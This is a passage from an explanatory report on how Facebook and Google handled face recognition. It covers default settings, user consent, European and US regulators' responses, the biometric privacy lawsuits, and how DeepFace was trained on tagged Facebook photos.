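Of the remaining 31 users, eight (26%) had no Face Recognition setting. Consumer Reports compared the users' ages, genders, devices, numbers of friends, account ages and whether they lived in Illinois, but none of these seemed to explain who lacked the setting. On four new accounts that Consumer Reports created, Tag Suggestions was set to "Friends". Users without the new setting also had trouble finding the old one, because the link in Facebook's explanation of face recognition led only to the main settings page.

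The organisation also tested whether the new switch worked by downloading the data archives of accounts that had the setting. The archives contained a file labelled "Face Recognition" with a long string of characters when the feature had been on for several days, but not when it was off. This suggests that the switch deleted the template, though an archive might not include everything Facebook stored.

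Two months later, the Justice Department explained the missing settings. Facebook had left about 30 million US users on the old setting because they had not yet seen the notice three times. It had also left about 30 million people who joined after April 2018 on the old setting. Face recognition was on by default for both groups.

These numbers fit the Consumer Reports study fairly well. McInnis put the number of US users at about 190 million, so 60 million would be about 32% of them. However, the department did not state that all the new users were in the United States, and the first group alone would be about 16%. The study was too small to distinguish 16% from 32%. Even a random sample of 31 people with eight positive results would be consistent with a true share of about 14% to 43%, and these participants were paid testers, not a random sample.

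In April 2018, Facebook changed its data policy to tell users that it applied face recognition to them "If you have it turned on". The Justice Department alleged that this misled the 60 million users, for whom it was on unless they turned it off. Facebook settled the case, which included other allegations, for $5 billion in July 2019.

### The change of default in September 2019

On 3 September 2019, Facebook began replacing the remaining Tag Suggestions settings with Face Recognition. Narayanan (2019), in *An Update About Face Recognition on Facebook*, wrote that people with the old setting would see a notice with a button to turn face recognition on or keep it off. If they did nothing, face recognition would be off, even if tag suggestions had been on. New users would get the new setting and information about it, and it would stay off unless they turned it on.

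People who already had the Face Recognition setting received no notice.

| User's situation | Did Facebook ask in 2019? | Result if the user did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Already had Face Recognition, switched on | No | It stayed on |
| Already had Face Recognition, switched off | No | It stayed off |
| Still had the Tag Suggestions setting | Yes | Face recognition was off |
| Joined after the change | Facebook gave information about the setting | Face recognition was off |

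This produced odd differences between similar users. Suppose two Americans joined Facebook in 2012 and never changed a setting. In early 2018, the first saw the notice about the new features three times and ignored it, so Facebook moved that user to Face Recognition and left the setting on. The second logged in less often, saw the notice only twice and stayed on Tag Suggestions. In September 2019, Facebook asked the second user for permission and, when it got no answer, stopped recognising that person. It never asked the first user, who remained enrolled.

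EPIC (2019) announced that face recognition would be off by default "for both new users and current users", but Facebook had promised this only for new users and for current users who did not yet have the Face Recognition setting.

The distinction also affects how to read Facebook's later statements about consent. When the company shut the system down in 2021, Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, referred to the people affected as those "who've opted in" and promised to delete more than a billion templates. That phrase is accurate only for people who had switched face recognition on themselves. Others had been on Facebook since the years when it was on by default and had never switched it off. This group was probably large, since most people leave default settings alone.

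### Facebook's defence and its critics

At the 2012 hearing, Sherman gave the U.S. Senate subcommittee Facebook's main defence of the default, which was that people had chosen to join Facebook and then chosen their friends. Friends could already see each other's photos, so in Sherman's view a suggested name exposed no additional information.

Franken, who chaired the hearing, replied that face data was so sensitive that users should have to opt in consciously. The friendship argument is a reasonable answer to worries about who sees a suggested name, but not to the question of whether Facebook should create and store a template.

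The two also disagreed about how clearly Facebook had told users about the feature. Sherman said that Facebook explained it in its data policy, on its help pages and on its blog. Franken showed the privacy screen for tag suggestions and the page linked from it, and pointed out that neither contained the words "facial recognition". By his count, users had to go through six screens to find those words. Sherman doubted the number but did not offer another. In 2017, Sherman wrote that Facebook had decided in 2010 to notify people and let them disable the feature. He did not mention the company's 2011 admission that it should have been clearer.

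Facebook argued that tagging protects people by giving them control, because a person who learns about a photo can object to it. Easier tagging would mean that more people found out. The 2017 alerts strengthened this argument by covering photos that nobody had tagged. But users could get the alerts only by letting Facebook keep a template of their face, and people without accounts could not get them.

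Sherman also compared face recognition with the early history of photography. In 1888, when cheap cameras were new, a newspaper warned its readers to "Beware the Kodak". Regulators acted against harmful uses such as stalking, rather than requiring camera licences or written consent from everyone in a picture. People got used to cameras, and society decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Sherman said it was too early to know whether face recognition would follow the same path.

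The comparison shows that people can come to accept a technology that first alarmed them, but it is weaker as an argument about consent. With a photograph, people who know the subject have to supply the name, whereas a template lets a company recognise the same person in later pictures. Kodak kept no index of the faces in its customers' photos. Facebook also had a direct interest in the point about written consent, because Illinois users were suing it under BIPA at the time.

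In the same post, Sherman wrote that Facebook had "no plans to introduce, features that tell strangers who you are", a concern that had often come up in the company's research. The company had also told Franken in 2012 that it had no current plans to identify strangers in real time, but neither statement ruled out a change of plans.

Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher who testified alongside Sherman in 2012, had warned about this. He called the restriction to friends a form of "self-restraint" by the companies and said it might later loosen to include friends of friends, and then everyone on the network. As evidence, he listed earlier changes through which Facebook had led users to share more, including the introduction of the News Feed in 2006 and changes to privacy settings in 2010.

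The limit could also fail without a change of policy. Franken described a Face.com phone app that showed people's names when a user pointed the camera at them, but was supposed to work only on the user's friends. Ashkan Soltani, a security researcher, found a flaw that appeared to let an attacker use the app to identify strangers. Acquisti said the flaw had also given Soltani access to other people's private photos. Facebook shut the app down after buying Face.com.

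Acquisti's prediction had not come true for tag suggestions by 2019, when Narayanan wrote that Facebook's technology "still does not recognize you to strangers". The company had instead expanded its use of templates created for tagging to include alerts and photo descriptions.

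## Google+ Find My Face and Google Photos

Before Google offered face tagging on Google+, it developed a phone app that could identify people from a picture, but never released it. Google asked Google+ users for permission before tagging their faces. Its later service, Google Photos, groups faces without asking everyone who appears in the pictures.

### The face search app that Google withheld

In March 2011, Hartmut Neven, a Google engineering director, described an app that would let users find a person's information by photographing their face (CNN, *Google making app that would identify people's faces*, 2011). It would recognise only people who had ticked a box giving Google permission. Neven said that Google could also link names to public pictures on sites such as Facebook and Flickr ("That we could do today"), but that privacy worries had often stalled such efforts inside the company.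 He mentioned women's fear that a man could photograph them in a bar and find out their address.

Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, was less keen on a release. Spak's *Google* (2011) reported that in May he said building a face database would be "crossing the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to do it. He expected some other company to cross that line. At a conference two weeks later, he said, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011) reported that the software was meant for Google Goggles, an app that recognised buildings and paintings from phone pictures.

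Schmidt later told an audience at the University of Minnesota that, given a picture of a room, the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures on the internet. The Star Tribune quoted him as saying that everyone had that many, through Facebook, university biographies "or other innocent things". The article gives no rate of wrong names, so the 50% figure cannot show how reliable a suggested name would have been.

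The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because Neven described a gallery of people who had agreed to be found, while Schmidt described a system that relied on whatever pictures were online. Schmidt may have been talking about what the software could do, and Neven about what Google planned to release. If so, Google held back even a version with an opt-in gallery. That version would have reversed Facebook's design by letting strangers search, but only for people who had consented.

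Google kept investing in face recognition and in July 2011 bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, known as PittPatt, for an undisclosed sum (*Google buys computer vision startup 'PittPatt'*, 2011). The company had grown out of research at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and became independent in 2004 (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Startups @ Google*, 2011). Researchers at the university had identified about 31% of students on a campus from Facebook photos, using face recognition software that Google later acquired (Welinder, *Facing Real-Time Identification in Mobile Apps & Wearable Computers*, 2014). Schmidt had rejected much the same kind of search.

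Google seems to have kept to its decision about a public tool. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the New York Times later reported that engineers at both Google and Facebook had built tools they claimed could name any face, and that neither company had released them.

### How Find My Face worked

Google announced Find My Face on 8 December 2011. The Register's *Creepy photo-tagging tech slotted into Google+* said the launch appeared to contradict Schmidt's statements in May. But Schmidt had objected to a general database for identifying people, and Find My Face suggested names only to people who probably already knew the person in the photo.

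Find My Face was off by default. When a user clicked on a photo, Google asked whether to turn it on. Google built a face model, its term for a face template, only after the user agreed. CNNMoney's *Google unveils 'Find My Face' tool* (2011) reported that Google built the model from the user's profile photo and any photos people had already tagged by hand.

Google then had to decide who should see the user's name as a suggestion. Facebook could use its lists of mutual friends. On Google+, users sorted people into groups called circles and could add someone without being added back, so Google estimated who knew whom. Benjamin Petrosky, a Google lawyer, said the company looked at signs such as how often two people interacted over Gmail or used the +1 button on posts, according to eWeek's *Facial Recognition Apps Carries Risk of User Privacy Violations, FTC Warns* (2011). If all the sharing went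 one way, Google took this as a sign that the two had no real connection.

Suppose Maya turns on Find My Face. Tom, a colleague in her circles, uploads a picture from an office party, and Google+ suggests her name. When Tom accepts the suggestion, the tag appears and Google notifies Maya, who can reject it. Google may also show the suggestion to Nina, who is not in Maya's circles but often exchanges emails with her. If Nina accepts it, the tag stays hidden until Maya approves it.

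Nina sees Maya's name suggested next to the face before Maya gets the request, so Maya's approval controls only whether the tag becomes public. This matters little if they know each other well, but Google's estimate of that could be wrong. Critics at a Federal Trade Commission workshop on the day of the launch pointed out that, because circles were one-way, Google could prompt people whom a user did not want tagging them.

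The Next Web's *'Find My Face' will help people on Google+ tag you* (2011) joked that the feature would help users remember the name of a man sitting in the corner at a party. Find My Face could do this only if the man had opted in and Google believed that he and the uploader knew each other.

### What the opt-in left open

Because Find My Face was opt-in, its gallery included only people who had agreed to be recognised. People who ignored the prompt had no face model, even if friends had tagged them, whereas on Facebook a friend's tags could make someone recognisable. Boulton (2011) reports in *Google’s Opt-In Facial Recognition Avoids Facebook’s Missteps* that Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos was uncomfortable with this kind of data gathering but called asking permission "the right approach".

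Like Facebook's, Google's software would normally have to compute a signature for every face in Tom's picture to find Maya, including the faces of people who had not opted in. Google wrote on a page about pattern recognition that recognition compares "known faces against a new face", but it did not explain there what it did with a new face that matched nobody.

Skipping photos from uploaders who had no contacts using the feature would have spared few people from face analysis. Suppose that 5% of users opt in, independently of one another, and that each uploader has 50 contacts. The chance that none of the 50 has opted in is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The software would still have to analyse every face in photos from the other 92% of uploaders, even though 95% of users had not agreed to face recognition.

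According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Find My Face*, the feature also prompted friends to tag people in previously uploaded pictures. To find Maya in a photo from before she opted in, Google had to either analyse the photo after she opted in or have already stored signatures of unnamed faces. Google did not specify which in its launch announcement. Storing those signatures would have meant keeping face data about people who had not opted in.

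### Face grouping in Google Photos

Google Photos, which Google launched in May 2015, uses face recognition to organise a user's own pictures. Google closed the consumer version of Google+ in 2019, but Google Photos continued.

Google's *Set up and manage your face groups* describes how Google Photos groups pictures by face. The software first detects whether a photo contains a face. If the library's owner has Face Groups switched on, the software then computes face models, estimates which ones represent the same person and groups those photos. The owner can then add a name or nickname to the group. The software may also use clothing and the time a photo was taken to group photos in which the face is not visible.

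This technique is called clustering. It needs no gallery of named people, because the software compares the faces in the library with one another. A library with *n* faces has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 faces form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 form almost 50 million. At a false match rate of one in a million, the larger library could produce up to about 50 false links, and a single one might merge two people's groups if the software joined every matching pair. Google Photos lets owners remove wrongly grouped pictures and prompts them to confirm whether two similar groups show the same person.

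Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* distinguishes clustering from recognition because clustering can find similar faces "without determining whose face is whose". This distinction holds only until the owner names a group. If Tom labels a group "Maya" and Google Photos adds next week's photo of her to it, the software has identified her for Tom. The gallery is very small, and by default only Tom can see the label, even if he shares the photos.

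Maya has no part in this process. Welinder criticised phone apps that identified people who had never seen the app's privacy notice, and recommended asking the right person for permission. For Find My Face, Google asked the person who would be recognised. For Google Photos, it relies on the library's owner, who tells Google to model "the faces that appear in your photos" by leaving Face Groups on. Someone who dislikes face recognition can switch it off in their own account but not in their friends' accounts.

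In 2017, Google Photos again began using faces to connect people's accounts. *Give and get the photos you care about* (Gallagher, 2017) introduced a feature that suggested whom to send pictures to, partly based on who was in them. Users could mark a face group as themselves, which automatically switched on a setting called "Allow contacts to recognize your face", according to SiliconANGLE's *How to get started with Google Photos’ new AI-powered sharing features* (2017). The feature resembled Find My Face, but suggested a recipient instead of a tag. Consent was less clear, because users who only wanted to label their own pictures also became recognisable to their contacts.

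### Apple's grouping on the device

Apple added face recognition to iPhoto, its Mac photo program, in 2009, around the time Google offered it in Picasa, an earlier photo service. Simson Garfinkel and Beth Rosenberg tried both for Technology Review. In a summary on Slashdot, Garfinkel called iPhoto "fun" and Google "creepy". iPhoto ran on the user's own computer and let users label people with ordinary names, while Picasa ran on Google's servers and had users identify people by email address.

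The difference matters when many people photograph the same man. One user may label him "Dad" and another "Joe", and nobody can tell from the labels alone that they mean the same person. His email address is the same in every library, so a company holding the labels could use it to collect pictures of him from all his friends. Google Photos now accepts nicknames and keeps labels private to each account, which removes much of this difference, but Google still stores the face models.

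Apple's current Photos app also analyses faces on the user's device, which makes it harder for Apple to build a central gallery of faces or lose one in a data breach. It doesn't address whether the people in the pictures consent to having their faces analysed on somebody else's phone.

### The Illinois and Texas cases

Illinois residents sued Google under BIPA over face grouping in Google Photos. Google won the main federal case, *Rivera v. Google*, on 29 December 2018. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds*, the court held that the alleged collection of face data had not caused the concrete injury required to sue in federal court. The court did not decide whether Google had violated BIPA.

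The dispute continued in state court, where Google agreed to pay $100 million. Judge Anna Loftus gave the settlement final approval on 28 September 2022, after more than six years of litigation, according to *$100 Million Google Photos Settlement* (2023), a notice from Bursor & Fisher, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. IAPP's *Google to pay settlement to Illinois residents for BIPA violations* (2022) reported that the settlement covered people who had appeared in a photo on Google Photos between May 2015 and April 2022 while living in Illinois. They did not need to have uploaded the photo, so the settlement included people whom the Face Groups switch leaves out.

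The expected payment fell as the number of claimants rose. In September 2022, when more than 418,600 people had filed claims, lawyers for the residents estimated about $142 each, according to *Class Action Looks to Cover Illinois Residents Whose Faces Were Scanned*. Eventually, more than 687,000 people were due about $95 each, according to the OECD's *Google Settles Illinois Biometric Privacy Lawsuit Over AI Face Recognition* (2023). Those payments total roughly $65 million, and lawyers' fees and other costs probably account for most of the rest of the settlement.

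Google also published rules on how long it keeps face data, which 9to5Google's *Google Photos face grouping has a new retention policy* attributed to the lawsuit. Under Google's *Face Groups retention policy*, switching the feature off deletes the owner's face groups, models and labels. Deleting a photo deletes the models made from it, and Google deletes all of an account's face data after more than two years of inactivity. All of these rules depend on what the library's owner does, so a person in the photos still has to ask the owner to delete them.

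Texas obtained far more money, but only part of its case concerned faces. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, searches in Chrome's private Incognito mode and biometric data. Texas had made the biometric claims in an October 2022 lawsuit, alleging that Google collected face geometry and voiceprints without consent through Google Photos, the Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max, a home device with a camera. The state announced a single total for all the claims, which doesn't show how much of the money was for face grouping.

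### What the comparison with Facebook can show

Google and Facebook made different choices about who had to agree and who could learn a name.

| System | Who decided whether the software could recognise a person | Who could learn the name |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Tag Suggestions | Facebook, unless the person opted out | The person's friends |
| Google's withheld app, as Neven described it | The person | Any user of the app |
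| Find My Face | The person | People Google believed the person knew |
| Google Photos face grouping | The owner of the photo library | The owner, by default |

Find My Face shows that a large company could build opt-in tag suggestions in 2011, so Facebook had no technical need to enrol people by default. It is much weaker evidence of how an opt-in would have worked on Facebook. Google+ had more than 40 million users in late 2011 (IAPP, 2011), while Boulton put Facebook's total at more than 800 million. Google+ was also only months old, so its users had had little time to build up tagged photos.

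No figure is available for how many Google+ users turned the feature on. If only 5% of people ever changed a setting, a photo of four contacts would contain an average of 0.2 recognisable people under an opt-in and 3.8 under an opt-out. That 19-fold difference would have given Facebook a strong commercial reason to keep its opt-out default.

Google also launched its feature after watching the criticism of Facebook, and sources familiar with the company's thinking told Boulton that it had learned from Facebook's privacy troubles. The milder reaction to Find My Face may therefore be partly due to timing and the small size of Google+, as well as the opt-in. Google Photos is a better test of the effect of scale, because it had 500 million users by 2017, according to Digital Trends' *Google Photos makes it easier to share your shots*. At that size, Google faced biometric lawsuits much like Facebook's,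 even though it kept the names private to each library.

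## What regulators asked for in 2011 and 2012, and Facebook's withdrawal from Europe

When Facebook brought Tag Suggestions to Europe in 2011, the feature was subject to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required companies to have a legal basis for storing personal data. German and Irish regulators examined the feature that year and disagreed about how much consent Facebook needed.

### Hamburg's demand for prior consent

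On 2 August 2011, Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, called on Facebook to delete the face data it had stored and to change its face-tagging feature or switch it off (Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg, 2011). He was worried about the database behind the software, which he thought was probably the world's largest collection of individuals' biometric features. He had no objection to software that made tagging friends easier.

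According to Facebook figures cited by Caspar, users had uploaded more than 75 billion photos and tagged more than 450 million people. Caspar did not say how many face templates Facebook had. If Facebook built them only from tagged photos, the number of people tagged is a rough upper limit for that summer.

Caspar called the opt-out misleading. Facebook had told his office in writing that turning off suggestions also deleted the biometric data, but on its help pages it told users only that the suggestions would stop. It also directed users who wanted their data deleted to a privacy setting that did not exist. Users could request deletion by writing to the "Facebook Photo Team" through a link elsewhere in the help system.

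Caspar held that storing biometric features required the person's clear consent beforehand, and that leaving a default setting unchanged did not count as consent. Repairing the opt-out would therefore not have satisfied him. In October he demanded that Facebook ask users before enabling the feature. Facebook introduced its own method, but Caspar found it insufficient and announced in November that he would take legal action, according to IAPP's *Caspar preparing legal remedy* (2011).

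### The Irish audit

Ireland's regulator had a more direct claim to supervise Facebook, because users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary. The Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011) reports an audit of that subsidiary carried out between October and December 2011. The audit covered the whole service, including advertising and data retention, and found that Facebook had a positive attitude to privacy.

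The auditors wrote that Facebook should have introduced face recognition more appropriately. They recommended extra steps, as a matter of best practice, so that Facebook could rely on users' consent. Facebook agreed to show users a notice at the top of the page when they logged in, up to three times if they ignored it. Users who ignored it all three times would stay enrolled, which Caspar would not have accepted as consent. Facebook used much the same procedure in the United States in 2018.

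The auditors also examined the disputed opt-out and confirmed that turning off tag suggestions triggered the function that deleted the user's template. This supports what Facebook had told Caspar, at least for the end of 2011.

Facebook agreed to talk to the Irish regulator before extending tag suggestions beyond confirmed friends. This promise gave the regulator advance warning of such a change, but not the power to veto it.

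### Checking for consent by recognising the face

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up of the EU's data protection authorities, began looking into face recognition because of Facebook's European launch, according to EFF. On 22 March 2012, the group adopted *Opinion 02/2012 on facial recognition in online and mobile services*. The text does not name Facebook, but its first example is a social network that builds templates from tagged photos and suggests tags for new ones.

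The opinion required informed consent from each person before the network created a template of their face. Accepting the site's general terms was not enough, because people do not join a social network for face recognition. The network had to ask for this consent separately, at registration or when it introduced the feature, and let users withdraw it easily. The uploader's consent did not cover anyone else in the picture.

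A strict consent rule is hard to apply to photos of several people. Suppose Lena uploads a photo of herself with Jonas, who has agreed to face recognition, and Mia, who has a Facebook account but has refused. A waiter without an account is standing behind them. To identify Jonas, the software must compute a signature for every face and compare it with the stored templates, so it also processes Mia's face and the waiter's. Facebook could ask Mia in advance, but it cannot ask the waiter. The Working Party acknowledged that if consent were the only possible legal basis for every step, "the entire service would be blocked".

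The Working Party let the network rely on a different legal basis for the early steps. Under the Directive, a company could process some personal data without consent if it had a legitimate interest in doing so and protected the rights of the people affected. The Working Party accepted that finding out whether someone had consented could be such an interest.

| Step | Legal basis the Working Party accepted | Condition |
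|---|---|---|
| Uploading a photo for face recognition | The uploader's consent | The network tells the uploader beforehand that it will analyse the faces |
| Detecting and comparing the faces of other people | The network's legitimate interest | The network deletes the resulting data if there is no match |
| Creating and storing a template | Informed consent of the person whose face it is | The network asks separately from its general terms |

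In Lena's photo, the software would suggest Jonas's name. Mia and the waiter have no templates, so their faces should produce no match. The network could use their signatures only to check for a match, and would then have to delete them. The Working Party also suggested offering Lena a tool to blur the faces that did not match. Blurring would hide Mia from people looking at the photo, but the software would already have analysed her face.

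This is a workable compromise, since it keeps Mia and the waiter out of the gallery while allowing Jonas to use the feature. But it stretches the idea of checking for consent, because the check is the same comparison that identifies Jonas. Mia's refusal prevents the network from naming her, but the network can still analyse her face in every new photo. The safeguard also fails if the software mistakes Mia for an enrolled friend, because the rule requires deletion only when there is no match.

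The Working Party was stricter about open-world search. Its example was a search engine that copies public photos from a social network and lets users find a person's profile by submitting a picture of that person. People had posted those photos for others to look at, so the search engine would need consent from everyone in its gallery, which it could not easily get from people it had not yet identified. The EU has since banned building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet.

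### Renewed pressure from Germany

Caspar had paused his case but reopened it on 15 August 2012 after talks with Facebook failed. AP's *German official* (2012) reported that he wanted the company to delete templates it had stored without explicit consent, while Facebook maintained that the feature complied with EU law. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported his demand alongside the Working Party's opinion, which now supported him on prior consent.

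Two weeks later, the neighbouring state of Schleswig-Holstein opened its own case. In a published letter to Mark Zuckerberg (ULD, 2012), the state's data protection authority considered three possible legal grounds for the templates and rejected them all.

- **Contract.** Facebook did not need face recognition to provide a user's account.
- **Legitimate interest.** Facebook's interest amounted to offering as many services as possible and staying ahead of competitors. The users' interest outweighed it, because people keep their faces for life and cannot change them as they can a name or an address.
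- **Consent.** Facebook had switched the feature on without asking, and users had to piece together an explanation from several pages.

The authority planned to order Facebook to obtain active consent in advance, explain the feature in plain German and delete within a month any templates made without consent. It gave the company six weeks to respond.

According to the letter, the software also measured the faces of people without accounts. But the planned order covered only registered users living in Schleswig-Holstein, so it would not have protected residents who had never joined Facebook. The Working Party's rule on deletion gave them at least some protection.

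The two German authorities also disagreed with the Irish regulator about which company they were regulating. ULD treated the American parent company as responsible for the templates and applied German law to it, whereas the Irish audit had named Facebook's Irish subsidiary as the responsible company. If Ireland was right, a German order might not have survived a court challenge, so an agreement with the Irish regulator was even more important.

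### The switch-off and the deletion of templates

That agreement came on 21 September 2012, when Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner published a follow-up review, *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2012). Facebook had already turned the feature off for new users in the EU and promised to delete existing users' templates by 15 October. It also agreed to give users a choice about face recognition and access to their own templates, according to EPIC's *Facebook Ceases Facial Recognition in European Union* (2012).

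Billy Hawkes, the Irish commissioner, said that Facebook had agreed to "go beyond our initial recommendations, in light of developments since then". TechCentral.ie's *Data Protection Commissioner gives Facebook all-clear in privacy report* does not quote him on what those developments were, but the most likely ones are the Working Party's opinion and the German cases. Facebook and the regulator still had to agree on how to ask users for consent. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, quoted Facebook as saying it hoped to offer "this great tool" to Europeans again after they agreed.

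Losing the templates was probably a bigger loss for Facebook than switching off suggestions, which it had already suspended earlier in 2012 to rework the software. If the feature returned, Facebook would have to enrol Europeans again from scratch, this time with their permission.

Both regulators checked the deletion by reading parts of Facebook's source code. In February 2013, a spokeswoman for the Irish regulator told TechCentral.ie that her office had also reviewed how Facebook ran the deletion, and was satisfied. The Hamburg regulator took longer. Ulrich Kühn, the head of its technical department, told Computerworld New Zealand (*Facebook deleted all EU facial recognition data, regulators confirm*) that Facebook had at first sent some code without explaining it. The reviewers were satisfied once the company supplied more information.

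These checks are good evidence that Facebook had a working deletion program and ran it. Reading code cannot rule out a forgotten backup, and Kühn said he could speak only about the German part of the case. Still, the regulators had more to go on than the company's word, unlike users who turned the feature off.

On 7 February 2013, Caspar withdrew the formal order he had issued against Facebook in 2012. He warned that he would open a new case if the feature came back without informed consent before any biometric enrolment. Facebook said it had no plans to bring tag suggestions back to the EU "for the moment", according to International Business Times' *Facebook Deletes Facial Recognition Data For EU Users*.

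That August, Facebook published a draft privacy policy that mentioned face recognition again. *Facebook's new face recognition policy astonishes German privacy regulator* (Essers, 2013) reported that Caspar asked the company whether it had changed its policy or made a translation mistake. The feature did not return to Europe for almost five more years.

### The US guidance on identifying strangers

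The FTC published its advice, *Facing Facts* (2012), a month after the Irish agreement. The report followed a workshop in December 2011 and more than 80 public comments. In it, FTC staff applied the agency's general privacy principles to several uses of the technology, including photo tagging and advertising screens that estimate a viewer's age and sex.

For tagging on a social network, the staff recommended that the network explain the feature clearly outside its privacy policy and give users an easy way to refuse. Users should also be able to turn the feature off later and have their biometric data deleted. The staff did not ask for an opt-in, so Facebook could meet most of this advice while leaving face recognition on by default.

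The FTC staff also asked companies to obtain a person's "affirmative express consent", meaning that the person actively agrees, before doing either of two things. The first was using a picture or the biometric data from it in a materially different way from what the company had promised when it collected the data. The second was identifying an anonymous person to someone who could not otherwise identify them.

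The second recommendation applies only when the searcher doesn't already know who is in the photograph. Suppose a man photographs a woman he doesn't know on a train and an app gives him her name. The app's maker should have asked for her consent first, whether or not the man agreed to the app's terms. If her brother uploads the same picture and Facebook suggests her name, the recommendation does not apply, because he already knows who she is.

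Restricting matches to friends only approximates this test, because some users could not name all their connections from a photo. Read literally, the guidance would require consent whenever a suggestion named a connection the uploader could not identify. A company cannot easily know whether an uploader recognises a face, which may be why the friends list served as a substitute.

The European regulators in the Working Party held that Facebook needed consent as soon as it stored a template, even if nobody ever saw a suggested name. The FTC staff reserved their strictest advice for cases where a stranger learns the person's name. The FTC approach strongly protects against open-world search but allows a company to build a large gallery first.

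The guidance was voluntary, and the staff said they did not intend advice that went beyond existing law to be a basis for enforcement. One of the five commissioners, J. Thomas Rosch, still thought it went "too far, too soon". In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2012), he objected that the staff relied on the FTC's power over unfair practices instead of its power over deceptive ones. He also saw no evidence that companies had misused the technology in the ways the staff feared, or soon would. On that view, companies would pay for safeguards against harm that might never happen. But a gallery built while regulators wait is hard to undo, as the effort to verify Facebook's European deletion showed.

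### The return to Europe in 2018

Facebook began offering face recognition to Europeans again in April 2018, shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 Directive on 25 May. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and for a social network the obvious exception is the person's explicit consent. Facebook therefore asked users in the EU for consent before turning on face recognition, as Caspar had demanded in 2011.

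The main objection was that Facebook's screens pushed people towards agreeing. In its June 2018 report *Deceived by Design*, the Norwegian Consumer Council, a government-funded consumer body, found that users could accept with one prominent button but had to go into a settings screen to refuse. Facebook warned those who refused that it would be unable to use face recognition if a stranger used their photo to impersonate them, but it did not present the disadvantages of agreeing as prominently.

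The warning was accurate, but it presented the choice mainly as one about safety. The same switch also still controlled tag suggestions, which makes it harder to call the consent specific to each use.

The faces of people who had not agreed raised a second difficulty. In April 2018, the Irish regulator said it was still asking Facebook whether the software had to scan them and had not settled whether the feature complied with the GDPR. The Working Party's 2012 compromise was harder to justify by then, because legitimate interest is not among the GDPR's exceptions for biometric data. A company could argue that a signature deleted within moments never identifies Mia or the waiter, but the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, rejected similar reasoning in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. In its example, a hotel that uses face recognition to spot consenting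 VIPs also needs consent from every other guest it scans.

Some users had trouble finding out what Facebook did with their faces. On 21 February 2020, one person asked Facebook for any personal data connected with its face recognition, according to a decision by the Irish regulator, now called the Data Protection Commission (2024). Dissatisfied with the reply, the person complained to the Hamburg authority on 2 March. The authority transferred the complaint to Ireland 14 months later, because the Irish regulator led the supervision of the company.

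Facebook published no figures on how many Europeans accepted or refused the offer. When it closed the system in 2021, it said more than a third of its daily users worldwide had face recognition switched on. That figure included Americans Facebook had enrolled by default, so it doesn't measure how many people agreed when asked.

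## Training face recognition on tagged photos

Facebook used tags to enrol particular people in its face recognition system, and European regulators had it delete the resulting face templates in 2012. Tags also show which pictures are of the same person, so Facebook's researchers could use them to train the network that computes signatures for everybody, and deleting a template does not undo that training.

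### Tags as labels

Enrolling Maya takes only photos tagged with her name, but engineers need labelled photos of thousands of people to train a network. The network learns from these photos which differences between two pictures come from light, age or expression, and which mean that the pictures show different people. For training, the label "Person 217" would work as well as Maya's name, as long as all her photos have it.

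Face.com, whose technology Facebook licensed before buying the company, trained on very large photo collections before DeepFace existed. Taigman and Wolf (2011) wrote in *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* that people had used Face.com to index almost 31 billion face images of more than 100 million individuals. The company trained some of its models on tens of millions of examples. Taigman and Wolf both later worked on DeepFace.

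Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in December 2010, and the DeepFace results came out in March 2014, a little over three years later. IAPP's *Facebook group reports vast facial verification improvements* described DeepFace that month as still solely a research project. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's First Amended Petition*, filed in a lawsuit against Meta, alleged that DeepFace existed only because Facebook had captured people's face data for more than a decade. But a decade is roughly how long Facebook ran face recognition on its site, so it can't be how long the company spent collecting data for the 2014 network.

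### How DeepFace learned from 4,030 people

Taigman and colleagues trained DeepFace on 4.4 million labelled faces from Facebook photos. The faces belonged to only 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 pictures of each, far more than the 53 tagged photos the average user had in early 2011. The best earlier method on the benchmark used to test DeepFace was trained on 99,773 images of 2,995 people, so Facebook had about 44 times as many pictures. People had supplied the labels, and about 3% were wrong.

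The network receives an aligned colour image of 152 by 152 pixels. Its first three layers pick out simple features such as edges and texture. The next three use different filters for different parts of the face, which works because alignment has put the eyes, nose and mouth in roughly fixed positions. This lets the network treat the area between the eyes and eyebrows, which helps a lot in telling people apart, differently from the area between the nose and mouth. But separate filters add many parameters, and the researchers wrote that they could use them only because they had so much labelled data.

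The last two layers combine information from the whole face. The first of them produces 4,096 numbers, and the second turns these into one score for each of the 4,030 people. If *o*ₖ is the score for person *k*, the network's probability for that person is

*p*ₖ = *e*^*o*ₖ / Σ *e*^*o*ₕ

where the sum runs over all 4,030 people. The training program then computes a loss, −log *p*ₖ, for the person named on the label. A network that guesses at random gives the right person a probability of 1 in 4,030, for a loss of about 8.3. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The program adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of 128 pictures to reduce the loss. It went through the whole collection about 15 times, which took three days.

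The researchers held back the newest 5% of each person's pictures to test whether the network could still recognise people as they aged. They also trained versions on fewer photos of the same people.

| Share of the photos used | Approximate number of faces | Wrong answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 440,000 | 20.7% |
| 20% | 880,000 | 15.1% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 10.9% |
| 100% | 4.4 million | 8.7% |

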